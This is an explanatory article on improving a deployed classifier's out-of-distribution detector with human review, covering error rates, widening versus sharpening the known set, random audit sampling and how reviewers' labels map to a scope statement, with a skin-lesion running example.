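# Updating a deployed classifier with human-reviewed out-of-distribution examples

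## What it means to add reviewed novel inputs to a classifier's known set

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into animal species or skin lesions into diagnoses. In use, it also receives inputs that fit none of its classes. Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the kinds that developers trained the classifier on and mean it to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. A companion program, the OOD detector, can flag inputs that look unfamiliar and pass them to a person. The person decides the case, and developers can also use the decision to update the data and settings that determine what the system treats as familiar. These updates can make the classifier more useful or more cautious, but they can also lead the system to classify inputs that nobody meant it to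 handle.

### Why an unfamiliar input still gets an answer

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, trained a skin-lesion classifier on four types of lesion from ISIC 2019, a public image collection: melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles), melanoma, dermatofibroma (a harmless fibrous lump) and vascular lesions. They used the collection's other four types, which include basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, as OOD inputs. If someone submits a picture of a basal cell carcinoma, the classifier returns one of the four names it was trained on, because a neural-network classifier must by definition output one of its trained classes (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019, *Outside the Box*).

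The probability attached to the answer gives little warning. Most classifiers end in a step called softmax, which turns raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to one, with no share set aside for "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, describe the consequence for a simple classifier that compares an input $x$ with the average $\mu_c$ of each class's training examples:

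$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, d(x,\mu_c)\right)}{\sum_{k} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, d(x,\mu_k)\right)}$$

Here $d$ is a distance. If an input is at distances 1 and 3 from two classes, the nearer class gets a probability of 73%. If the input is much farther away, at distances 100 and 120, the nearer class gets more than 99.99%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the distances, so an input that resembles nothing in the training data can still get a probability near 100% for one class.

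This design assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. The assumption remains common in practice despite hundreds of papers on OOD detection. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of disease recognition in apple orchards, describes deployed deep-learning systems as largely closed-world, with no built-in way to decline to classify an input.

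### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

An OOD detector supplies the missing answer by comparing a score $s(x)$ with a threshold $\lambda$. The score measures how familiar an input looks, and a higher score means more familiar. If $s(x) > \lambda$, the system accepts the input as ID and gives the classifier's answer. Otherwise it withholds the answer and sends the input to a person.

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which should be low if the classifier is unsure about classes it never saw. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II*, a technical introduction, calls this a common baseline and cites experiments in which it worked poorly, as the arithmetic above suggests it would. Other scores use the activations before softmax or the distance to stored examples.

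Whatever the score, the detector can err in two directions. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, a method for updating detectors with human feedback, define the two rates this way, with $\mathcal{D}_0$ for the distribution of OOD inputs and $\mathcal{D}_1$ for that of ID inputs:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_0}\left[s(x) > \lambda\right], \qquad \mathrm{TPR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_1}\left[s(x) > \lambda\right]$$

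The false positive rate (FPR), or wrong acceptance rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts. The true positive rate (TPR), or known acceptance rate, is the share of ID inputs that it accepts. The remaining ID inputs are false alarms, which are sent to a person unnecessarily. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so for a given score, reducing wrong acceptances means more false alarms.

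**A "false positive" in this sense is a foreign input that the detector accepted, not a false alarm.** The literature uses the term both ways. Henzinger and colleagues use it to mean a false alarm. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD as the positive class, so its false positives are ID inputs that the detector flagged. *OpenOOD* (2022) counted ID inputs as positive, but its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts OOD inputs as positive and reverses the score, so that a higher number means a more foreign input.

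To compare detectors, researchers often set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of ID inputs, then report the percentage of out-of-distribution inputs it wrongly accepts, called FPR95. On the skin-lesion task, Ye and colleagues measured an FPR95 between 70% and 85% for eight detectors working without human review. Suppose a clinic submits 1,000 lesions of the four known types and 100 of other types, and FPR95 is 80%. The system sends 70 lesions to a dermatologist, 50 of known types and 20 of other types. It misdiagnoses the remaining 80 lesions of other types, and the dermatologist never sees them.

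### New classes and new conditions

An input can be unfamiliar because it belongs to a new class or because it shows a known class under new conditions. Basal cell carcinoma is a new class for the skin-lesion system, which makes it an example of semantic shift. A melanoma photographed with a different camera is an example of covariate shift, because the class is known but the conditions are new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, and notes that a change in operations can cause both shifts at once.

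Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not $P(C \mid X)$, where $X$ is the input and $C$ is its class. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift as the reverse, a change in $P(C \mid X)$ with $P(X)$ held fixed. This definition is hard to reconcile with practice, since a new class normally brings new-looking inputs with it. Yang and colleagues also note that a shift in the labels triggers a shift in the inputs.

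Nearly everyone counts inputs from a new class as OOD, but researchers disagree about known classes under new conditions. Zhang and colleagues treat these as in-distribution because they think a classifier should recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Yang and colleagues agree for most tasks but make an exception for high-risk ones such as medical image classification, where a system may have to refuse any input that departs from its training conditions. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) includes imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group among those conditions in medicine. It adds that detecting inputs that depart from them can help a model generalise if it keeps learning from those inputs.

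Whether the melanoma from the new camera counts as ID depends on what the developers have committed to covering, so it can't be settled statistically. This is why a system of this kind needs a scope statement, a written list of the classes and conditions that the classifier is meant to handle.

### The known set and the acceptance region

The known set is the collection of examples, both original and later approved, that the system treats as familiar. It is finite, so a person could in principle review all of it. The acceptance region is every input the system would answer without sending it to a person, including countless inputs nobody has ever seen. Developers edit the known set directly, which changes the acceptance region through the score and the threshold.

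Henzinger and colleagues' monitor records the outputs of chosen neurons for every correctly classified training example and puts the tightest possible box around the values for each class (or for each of several clusters within a class). It accepts a prediction only if the new input's values fall inside a box belonging to the predicted class. In their two-neuron example, one class has four training points, whose values run from 0.30 to 0.52 on one neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the other. If a reviewer approves a fifth example at (0.60, 0.40), the box expands to include it, reaching two and a half times its original area. A later input at (0.57, 0.43) would then fall inside the box, although no reviewer has approved anything quite like it. As long as each class keeps a single box, further examples can enlarge the region but never shrink it.

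A few reviewed inputs can have the same large effect on a real detector. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, studied a factory-inspection detector that stores features of small patches from pictures of non-defective products. It scores a new picture by the distance between its most unusual patch and the stored ones. When a reviewer clears a wrongly flagged picture, all 784 of its patches can be added to the store, which began with only 470 for toothbrushes. The researchers simulated the reviewer with the dataset's own labels and tested the detector on pictures not used in the correction process. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen non-defective one, rose from 0.826 to 0.972. A single round of correction could contribute 0.139, nearly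 the whole gain.

In that experiment, the large effect of the added examples helped because their labels were right and the original store held few examples. A wrongly approved example has just as large an effect. Abbas and colleagues warn that one defective item mislabelled as sound is enough to poison the store.

### Widening and sharpening

A reviewed input can go back into the system in two ways, with different effects on what "familiar" means.

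In *widening*, the reviewer approves the input as something the system should answer, and the developers add it to the known set, either as another example of an existing class or as the first example of a new one. The acceptance region then grows around it. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) widens the known set with a monitor that collects human-labelled examples of a new class until there are enough to train the network on that class.

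*Sharpening* happens when the reviewer confirms that the input is foreign. The known set and the scope statement don't change, and the input becomes a counterexample to help the detector separate known inputs from foreign ones. Yamada and colleagues' method does this by keeping the ID data fixed after training and accumulating only confirmed OOD inputs. The system periodically learns a new score meant to accept as many ID inputs as possible while keeping wrong acceptances under a chosen limit. Sharpening need not make the system reject more known inputs, because a score that separates the two groups better can accept more known inputs at the same wrong acceptance rate.

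Hendrycks and colleagues had already shown that training on some outliers helps a model detect other kinds. They took their outliers from large public datasets, without human review, to give the model "a more conservative concept of the inliers". A classifier for house numbers, trained against ordinary photographs, became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. This generalization can also cause errors. When Abbas and colleagues gave their detector a second store for confirmed defects, about 28 rejected pictures shifted its scores for a wide range of normal appearances towards "defect", and AUROC fell by 0.226 for pills and 0.299 for screws.

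A wrong approval during widening leads the system to answer inputs it should have handed over, and nobody may notice, whereas a wrong counterexample during sharpening sends more ordinary inputs to reviewers, who will at least see them. Widening also changes what the error rates measure. Once basal cell carcinoma joins the list, accepting one is no longer an error, so wrong acceptance rates from before and after the change describe different tasks. Sharpening doesn't change the task, so the rates remain comparable if the test inputs do too. Since each approval can make the next borderline input look familiar, repeated widening can lead to boundary drift, a gradual movement of the acceptance region that nobody decided on as a whole.

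Bendale and Boult introduced the loop in a paper at a 2015 computer-vision conference. Earlier work on open-set recognition had required classifiers to reject unknown classes but kept the list of known classes fixed. Bendale and Boult defined *open-world recognition* as a cycle in which a recogniser marks some inputs as unknown, people label them, and a learning step adds the new classes to the list. Their system added a class by averaging the features of its labelled examples and storing the average. Under their definition, human review can only widen the known set. The label 0 is reserved for "unknown", and the human labelling step can return any class number except 0, so every reviewed novelty ends up in some class.

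### One image round the loop

Suppose the skin-lesion system has a threshold of 0.70, and a picture of a basal cell carcinoma arrives. The classifier's best guess is melanoma, but the OOD score is 0.62, so the system withholds the guess and sends the picture to a dermatologist. In Ye and colleagues' procedure, the dermatologist only has to give a diagnosis or judge whether the case falls within the system's intended use. The system then translates that answer into ID or OOD by checking the list of covered classes. (Their experiments used the dataset's labels in place of physicians' answers.) Basal cell carcinoma is not on the list, so the picture is OOD and becomes a counterexample.

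Their method then stores the picture's features and adjusts the scores of later ones. It finds a new picture's closest match among the confirmed ID examples and its closest match among the confirmed OOD examples, with similarities $S_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{OOD}}$, and computes

$$s_{\mathrm{final}} = s + 0.08\,\left(S_{\mathrm{ID}} - S_{\mathrm{OOD}} + H\right)$$

where $H$ is $+1$ or $-1$, according to which match is closer, if the closer one reaches a similarity of 0.8, and zero otherwise. Say a second basal cell carcinoma arrives with a score of 0.74, enough to pass. Its similarity to the stored counterexample is 0.85, and to the nearest approved picture 0.60. The adjustment is $0.08 \times (0.60 - 0.85 - 1) = -0.10$, the final score is 0.64, and the picture goes to the dermatologist.

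If the first picture had turned out to be a melanoma in odd lighting, and the scope statement had covered such lighting, the same steps would have stored it on the ID side and raised the scores of similar pictures. The clinic might also decide that it wants the system to diagnose basal cell carcinoma after all. It would then need a new scope statement, enough labelled examples and a classifier with a fifth class. It would also need to update the detector, which, as Lukina and colleagues stress, has to adapt along with the classifier. Unless someone moves the old counterexample to the ID side, it will keep lowering the scores of basal cell carcinomas even after the classifier has been trained to diagnose them.

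## Choosing which inputs a person reviews

If the first basal cell carcinoma had scored above the threshold, the system would have reported it as a melanoma and no dermatologist would have checked it. The choice of inputs for review determines which of the system's mistakes its developers can learn about and how many hours the reviewers spend.

Suppose that in one month a system receives 10,000 inputs, 8,000 ID and 2,000 OOD. It accepts 95% of the ID inputs, or 7,600, and wrongly accepts 5% of the OOD inputs, or 100. That makes 7,700 accepted inputs and 2,300 flagged ones. (A wrong acceptance rate of 5% is optimistic: the skin-lesion detectors did far worse.)

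### Four ways to fill the review queue

The obvious rule is to review every input the detector flags. This requires 2,300 reviews, 400 of them for false alarms. Many teams have to do this because the system withholds its answer on flagged inputs and someone must supply one. The rule misses the 100 OOD inputs that the system accepted.

If reviewers can't get through 2,300 inputs, they need to decide which to review first. *PairAudit* (2026), a method for guiding human review of a classifier's predictions, uses a baseline in which reviewers start with the least confident predictions and stop when the budget runs out, leaving the rest unreviewed. A better ranking changes which inputs they review, but not how many.

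If a team reviews only inputs that score near the threshold, it can reduce the amount of reviewing as much as it likes by narrowing the band. A reviewer's answer near the threshold may well change a decision, while an answer far below it usually confirms that the detector was right. Ye and colleagues, for example, review inputs in a band just on the accepted side of the threshold. This rule misses confident mistakes, because an OOD input that scores as high as a typical ID input is far from the threshold.

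Selecting inputs that differ from one another avoids using 300 reviews on 300 near-identical pictures. It takes more computing, because the program has to compare the candidates with each other, and it may include only one or two examples of a common kind of error. The results are also hard to convert into an error rate, because an input's chance of selection depends on what else is in the pool.

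Reviewing a random share of both flagged and accepted inputs gives every input a known chance of review, which is needed to estimate the error rate. The drawback is that finding each OOD input among the accepted ones takes many reviews, because most accepted inputs are fine. In the example, a reviewer would look at 77 accepted inputs for each OOD input found.

### One-sided feedback

Reviewing only flagged inputs produces *one-sided feedback*, which means that the true answer is revealed after one of the system's two decisions but never after the other. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. An OOD detector gets feedback only on the inputs it rejects. If it wrongly flags a melanoma, a dermatologist corrects the mistake, but no one reviews a basal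 cell carcinoma that it wrongly accepts. The carcinoma goes out with a diagnosis attached, and the review records show no wrong acceptances, however many there were.

The training data end up with the same gap. Each month the reviewers in the example can add 400 cleared inputs and 1,900 counterexamples, but these all score below the threshold, so inputs above it get no new labels.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a system of this kind may never correct itself. Their learner estimates a value for each input, accepts the input if the estimate exceeds a cutoff, sees labels only for accepted inputs, and refits on all the labels so far. Suppose one input in ten belongs to a group that shares no features with the rest, and the group's true value is slightly above the cutoff. The learner starts with a random labelled sample, but noise in that sample can put its estimate for the group below the cutoff.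 It then rejects every later example from the group and gets no more labels for it. Labels for other inputs carry no information about the group, so the estimate never changes, and the losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An OOD detector would make the opposite error with a foreign class whose pictures score slightly above the threshold and resemble nothing that reviewers have labelled. It would keep accepting those pictures without sending them for review.

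The proof assumes a generalized linear model, which passes a weighted sum of features through a fixed curve, and a kind of input that shares no features with the others. Hendrycks and colleagues found that counterexamples of one kind often help a neural network detect another, so a blind spot may shrink even if nobody reviews inputs from it. But nobody can tell whether it has shrunk without reviewing some accepted inputs.

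The classic remedy comes from Helmbold and colleagues, who called the problem *apple tasting* because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite into it. Their learner overturns some of its negative predictions at random, and does so less often over time. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies the idea to a program that normally consults an expert only when it predicts that a rule of thumb is wrong, but occasionally consults the expert anyway. The program keeps a separate tasting scheme for each answer the rule of thumb can give, because some answers are much more common than others. An OOD system could likewise run a separate audit for each predicted class, so that predictions of a rare class such as dermatofibroma are also checked. Theoretical work continues with *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), which studies when a learner that chooses the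 order of its examples can keep its number of mistakes growing more slowly than the number of examples.

Tasting doesn't always improve learning. According to Jiang and colleagues, Sculley tried Helmbold's method on spam filtering and found it less effective than learning from whatever labels came in. That result concerns how well the filter learned. Even when a filter learns well, its operators can still lack an estimate of its errors on inputs whose labels stay hidden.

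*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, describes what can happen when nobody checks any of the inputs a model rejects. Stripe's model blocked payments with a high fraud score, so nobody found out whether those payments were fraudulent. A year later, the company trained a new model in the same way on the same amount of data, and it did much worse in validation. Manapat concedes that fraudsters change their behaviour, but attributes the drop mainly to the old model, which had been altering the data the new one learned from.

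### The audit sample

In OOD detection the remedy is an *audit sample*, a random selection of accepted inputs that a person reviews. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, send every flagged input to an expert and each accepted one with probability $p$, which they set at 0.2 in all their experiments. To estimate the wrong acceptance rate, they count an OOD input once if it was flagged and $1/p$ times if it was found in the audit. They prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, and use confidence bounds on it to adjust the threshold. The probability stays constant rather than falling over time as in Helmbold's scheme, so the audit can detect new kinds of OOD input that arrive later.

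The weight $1/p$ comes from survey statistics. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, explain it as the number of units in the population that one sampled unit represents. If $p$ is 0.05, each find represents 20 inputs, itself and 19 that nobody reviewed. The method works only if every unit has some chance of selection. Dagdoug and Haziza note that it fails under cut-off sampling, which deliberately excludes units above or below a threshold. Reviewing only flagged inputs is a form of cut-off sampling.

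If $A$ is the true number of OOD inputs among the accepted ones and the audit finds $k$ of them, the estimate and its standard error (its typical distance from the truth) are

$$\hat{A} = \frac{k}{p}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat{A}) = \sqrt{A\,\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

In the example, $A$ is 100. An audit of 5% finds about 5 of the 100, which gives an estimate of $5/0.05 = 100$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{100 \times 19}$, or about 44. If the audit found 3 one month and 8 the next, the estimate would rise from 60 to 160 even though the system hadn't changed. An audit of 20% finds about 20, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{100 \times 4} = 20$.

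| Share of accepted inputs audited | Extra reviews | OOD inputs found, on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 385 | 5 | 44 |
| 10% | 770 | 10 | 30 |
| 20% | 1,540 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 3,850 | 50 | 10 |

The flagged inputs already need 2,300 reviews, so a 5% audit adds 17% to the workload and a 20% audit adds 67%. A team that can wait can instead audit 5% for four months, which takes the same 1,540 reviews as auditing 20% for one month. If nothing changes in the meantime, the error is similar, at 22% of the estimated total instead of 20%.

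To estimate the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, the team divides the estimated 100 accepted OOD inputs by the estimated total of 2,000 (1,900 flagged plus 100 accepted), which gives 5%. Dividing by the 1,905 OOD inputs that reviewers saw would make little difference here. But if the detector accepted 80% of the 2,000 OOD inputs, dividing by the number reviewers saw would give $1{,}600/480$, or 333%, which is impossible.

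An audit that finds no OOD inputs is weak evidence that the system accepted none. If the system had accepted only 20, a random audit of 5% of accepted inputs would miss all of them 36% of the time.

The estimate also multiplies reviewers' mistakes by $1/p$. The 5% audit contains about 380 ID inputs, and if a reviewer wrongly calls 1% of those OOD, this adds nearly 4 false finds to the 5 real ones and raises the estimate from 100 to about 176. The problem gets worse as the target gets rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the finds are false. Since an audit produces so few finds, getting a second opinion on each one takes little extra work.

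### Auditing some accepted inputs more than others

A uniform audit spends most of its reviews on inputs that look ordinary. An audit can favour suspicious inputs and stay unbiased, as long as every input has a known, nonzero chance of being reviewed and each find is weighted by one over that chance. In the scheme that Manapat describes, Stripe at first lets through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Each of these gets a weight of 20, both in measuring the current model and in training the next one. Stripe then replaces the flat rate with a curve that lets through many payments with scores just past the blocking threshold and hardly any that are almost certainly fraudulent. This audit lets some fraud through, whereas auditing an OOD detector takes only reviewers' time.

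Suppose the team audits 15% of the 1,700 accepted inputs nearest the threshold and 2% of the other 6,000, which takes 375 reviews. If 90 of the 100 wrong acceptances lie near the threshold, the standard error falls from 44 to about 32. If only 50 of them do, it rises to about 52, because each wrong acceptance found among the other 6,000 counts as 50. The estimate is right on average in both cases, but its precision depends on whether the team guessed correctly where the detector's mistakes are. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) reduces the effect of large weights by dividing by the total weight of the sample instead of the known size of the population. The estimate is then no longer exactly unbiased, but it varies less.

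Pinterest has audited a weighted sample of content every day for more than a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its policies, according to Dobi and colleagues. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant gives every item some chance. If the risk score becomes less accurate, the estimates tend to become less precise rather than biased. A multimodal language model, checked against human specialists, labels the sample at less than a tenth of the cost of human review alone. Pinterest is measuring policy violations rather than OOD inputs, but the sampling problem is the same.

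### Choosing a few hundred labels from a pool

A random audit finds only one counterexample per 77 reviews, so it is a slow way to gather them for training. Haoyue Bai at the University of Wisconsin–Madison led two studies that looked for a faster one. Both used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as the ID data. The standard unlabelled pool was 40% clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 50% CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, and 10% foreign pictures from another collection, such as textures or house numbers. Both studies call the noisy pictures OOD too, but reviewers give them their usual class, and FPR95 counts only the foreign pictures that the detector accepts. The new labels train both the classifier and the detector.

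Bai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, rank the pool by a gradient score. For each picture they calculate the gradient, which describes how the classifier's parameters would have to change to fit its own predicted label better, and subtract the average gradient of the ID training data to get a vector $g_i$. They then find the single direction $v$ along which the vectors of the whole pool spread out most, and compute

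$$\tau_i = \langle g_i, v \rangle^2$$

Unlike with the earlier OOD scores, a high value here means that a picture looks *less* familiar. In a single round, people label the $k$ pictures with the highest values.

With textures as the foreign pictures, FPR95 was 22.2% after 100 labels, 7.5% after 500, 4.9% after 1,000 and 3.6% after 2,000. The best earlier method, SCONE, learned from the same kind of pool without human labels and had an FPR95 of 37.2%. When the 1,000 pictures to label were chosen at random, FPR95 was 9.5%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having labels at all, and the selection rule roughly halved the remaining FPR95. BADGE, a method that looks for varied as well as uncertain examples, reached 8.8%. Ranking by the energy score, which summarises the classifier's raw outputs, gave 10.9%, which is worse than random selection.

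Random selection could easily find foreign inputs here because they made up a tenth of the pool, so 1,000 randomly chosen inputs would include about 100 textures. If only one input in 1,000 were foreign, a sample of that size would include about one.

*AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) concentrates labels around the score at which foreign pictures are as common as pictures of known classes, clean or noisy. The detector is least able to tell the two groups apart there, so labels correct the most mistakes. This score isn't known in advance, so the method uses half of the label budget to find it with a noisy binary search. In each round, a person labels a random picture from the interval of scores that could contain it, and the program narrows the interval. The other half of the budget is for labeling the pictures closest to that score, split equally between the two sides.

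The table compares the rules in both studies, with textures as the out-of-distribution pictures. "Near the boundary" means closest to the score cutoff that accepts 95% of in-distribution pictures.

| Pool and label budget | Pictures chosen | Clean, known class | Noisy, known class | Foreign | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% foreign, 100 labels, gradient score | Least familiar | 0 | 57 | 43 | 22.2% |
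| | Near the boundary | 44 | 50 | 6 | 41.7% |
| | Half of each | 25 | 51 | 24 | 36.2% |
| 30% foreign, 500 labels, energy score | Least familiar | 0 | 87 | 413 | 8.5% |
| | Near the boundary | 67 | 263 | 170 | 9.5% |
| | AHA's rule | 17 | 219 | 264 | 4.7% |

In the smaller experiment, labeling 100 inputs near the boundary produced a worse detector than SCONE with no labels, apparently because only six of those inputs were foreign. This is evidence against the common advice to review the inputs closest to the threshold, at least when the labeling budget is small and foreign inputs are scarce. Ye and colleagues found that choosing inputs from their own band helped modestly on four medical datasets. Their average FPR95 was 60.3%, compared with 62.5% for random choice, though random choice did better on one of the four.

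AHA's advantage depends on the pool too. When 30% of the pool was foreign, labelling the least familiar pictures used many of the labels on obvious cases, and AHA did clearly better. The gap narrowed with more labels, to 2.0% against 2.6% at 2,000. In the standard mix, with 1,000 labels and the gradient score, AHA's FPR95 was 5.6%, slightly worse than the 4.9% from labelling the top of the ranking. Averaged over five foreign collections, AHA's FPR95 was 3.5%, against 19.3% for SCONE, and its accuracy on noisy pictures was 90%, against 85%. In each experiment the foreign test pictures came from the same collection as those in the pool, so these gains were measured on kinds of input that reviewers had already labelled. AHA could do much worse on a foreign class that first appears after the labelling.

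### Deciding as inputs arrive

Both of Bai's methods choose from a pool that someone has already collected. The top 1,000 can't be identified until every input has a score, the direction $v$ depends on the whole pool, and the binary search needs a picture from whichever interval it has reached. A deployed system has to decide whether to answer as each input arrives, and Ye and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on human feedback. A team can still rank last month's logs to choose training examples, but by then people may have acted on the wrong answers.

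The random audit of Vishwakarma and colleagues works on a stream, because selection depends only on the input's own score, the current threshold and a random draw with a set probability. The workload varies a little. A 5% audit of 7,700 accepted inputs a month averages 385 reviews and usually falls between 350 and 420.

If reviewers need a fixed number, they can use the method that Dobi and colleagues describe, weighted reservoir sampling. For each item $j$ with weight $w_j$, the program draws a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1 and computes a key:

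$$\kappa_j = -\frac{\log U_j}{w_j}$$

The sampler keeps the $m$ items with the smallest keys, dropping the one with the largest key whenever an item with a smaller key arrives. Suspicious items have larger weights and so tend to get smaller keys, which makes them more likely to stay. Exactly $m$ items remain at the end of the day, however long the stream. The largest remaining key, $K$, also gives each item's approximate chance of selection, $1 - e^{-w_j K}$, which the team needs to weight what the reviewers find. Reviewers get their list only at the end of the day. This is fine for an audit, but flagged inputs need a separate queue because someone is waiting for an answer.

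## Deciding what a reviewed input is and whether it belongs

The simplest review screen shows a flagged picture with two buttons, "accept" and "reject". The accept button combines two questions, what the picture shows and whether the classifier should handle pictures of that kind. Suppose a dermatologist accepts a basal cell carcinoma. They may have mistaken it for a melanoma, which would be an error in one label, or they may have recognised it and thought that a skin-lesion system should diagnose such a common cancer, which would be a proposal to change what the product does. The developers can't tell which from the click.

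### Why reviewers should only name the input

A dermatologist is qualified to identify a lesion, but the scope statement determines whether the system should answer. The reviewer can therefore name the input and let a program look up whether that name is in scope, as in Ye and colleagues' mapping of diagnoses to in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

People answer the two questions differently even when one answer should follow from the other. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used four invented rules, including a policy for school meals and a code for dogs in apartment buildings. An item broke a rule if it had any of three features, such as high sugar content. One group said which features each item had without seeing the rule, while another group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. With 20 people per group judging each item, the two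 methods gave significantly different results for 3.5% of online comments and 37.8% of meals. People who saw the rule usually found fewer violations.

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging a violation is a holistic process, and that a model meant to reproduce such judgments should learn from people's direct verdicts. This doesn't count against splitting the questions here, because a scope statement is meant to record what the developers have tested, and a reviewer's sense that an input is close enough doesn't change what was tested. However, the experiment suggests that a literal lookup will sometimes give an answer that most reviewers would reject. Reviewers need a way to report such cases to whoever maintains the scope statement, who can then change the wording for all inputs instead of making one exception.

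Reviewers can also be poor at applying written rules. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. Participants caught 82% of the planted errors that were wrong digits or similar slips, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions shown on the screen. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they had put a breast image in the right category. They chose the right management after choosing the wrong category in only 4.3% of evaluations. Outside influence seems to affect reviewers less when they categorize an input than when they decide what to do about it.

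A specific name is also better evidence that an input is OOD than "none of the known classes". *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined pictures from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier annotators had marked 474 of its 50,000 validation pictures as showing no known class. The paper counted a picture as OOD only if its annotators could name what the picture showed, and 43.2% of the 474 passed. Another 41.6% showed a known class, and 15.2% stayed ambiguous. These pictures were among the hardest in the collection, so the figures don't give an ordinary error rate, but they show how easily "none of these" can mean that the annotator failed to recognise something.

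### What the scope statement has to define

A list of class names leaves many cases undecided. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked samples of 400 pictures from collections that researchers had been using as OOD tests for ImageNet. In the worst collection, 59.5% of the pictures they could classify contained a known class. Some overlaps came from the categories themselves, such as "hayfield" and the known class "hay". Others were incidental, like the oranges behind a flying fox, a kind of bat that ImageNet doesn't cover. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat a picture as ID if a known object appears anywhere in it. Developers whose classifier should name the main subject would want to treat the flying fox picture as OOD, so they need to write down which rule applies.

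Reviewers also need to define what each class includes. ImageNet's orangutan class lists the common name "orangutan" and the Latin name of the Bornean species. Bitterwolf and colleagues decided that a Sumatran orangutan could not count as OOD because it fits the common name, though not the Latin one.

Nobody is likely to foresee all such cases. When Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they expected earlier analyses of the dataset to give them reliable guidelines in advance. But they had to keep revising the definitions because of questions such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. They then started a second pass to check the earlier labels against the final guidelines.

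A team running an update loop can make such revisions easier by storing the name the reviewer gave each input, along with the version of the scope statement that the program used. If the clinic later adds basal cell carcinoma to its list, the program can find every old counterexample with that name and move it without asking a dermatologist to look again, which would not be possible if the team had stored only "reject".

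### Where each reviewed input goes

Once the reviewer has named the input and the program has checked its scope, the input can go to one of several places.

| Finding | Skin-lesion example | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, wrongly flagged | A typical melanoma | Training data, or the calibration set if drawn at random for it |
| Known class under new conditions | A melanoma from a new camera | As above if the scope statement covers the camera; counterexamples if it excludes it; holding queue if it doesn't mention it |
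| Candidate new class | A basal cell carcinoma that the clinic may want to cover | Holding queue, and temporarily the counterexamples |
| Outside scope | A burn | Counterexamples |
| Damaged input | A picture that is half black | Nowhere; someone takes a new picture |
| Suspected manipulation | A lesion that someone seems to have edited | Holding queue, for a security check |
| Cannot tell | A lesion too small to identify | Holding queue for a second opinion; nowhere if that fails |

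No example should go into both the training data and the calibration set, because a model's scores on examples it was trained on are misleadingly good. The calibration set needs both inputs that reviewers cleared after a flag and confirmed ID inputs from the audit sample, in the right proportions. The flagged inputs all scored low, so using them alone would make known inputs look less familiar to the detector than they usually are.

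Inputs from a candidate new class are OOD today, just like inputs outside the classifier's scope, but someone may later decide to cover that class. Until then, the inputs can serve as counterexamples, provided the developers can find them again.

Damaged pictures need care even though the classifier learns nothing about lesions from them. If reviewers approve every damaged picture whose diagnosis they can guess, the acceptance region grows to include blur and missing pixels. Detectors don't always catch such inputs on their own. Bitterwolf and colleagues made synthetic pictures that imitate problems such as camera failure, and surprisingly many detectors did poorly on them. A team can keep a few damaged pictures to test its own detector.

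Inputs from a suspected attempt to manipulate the classifier must stay out of every set until someone has investigated. A person who wants a certain kind of picture to pass could submit many borderline versions and wait for reviewers to approve some.

### How a 5% error rate spoils a third of the approvals

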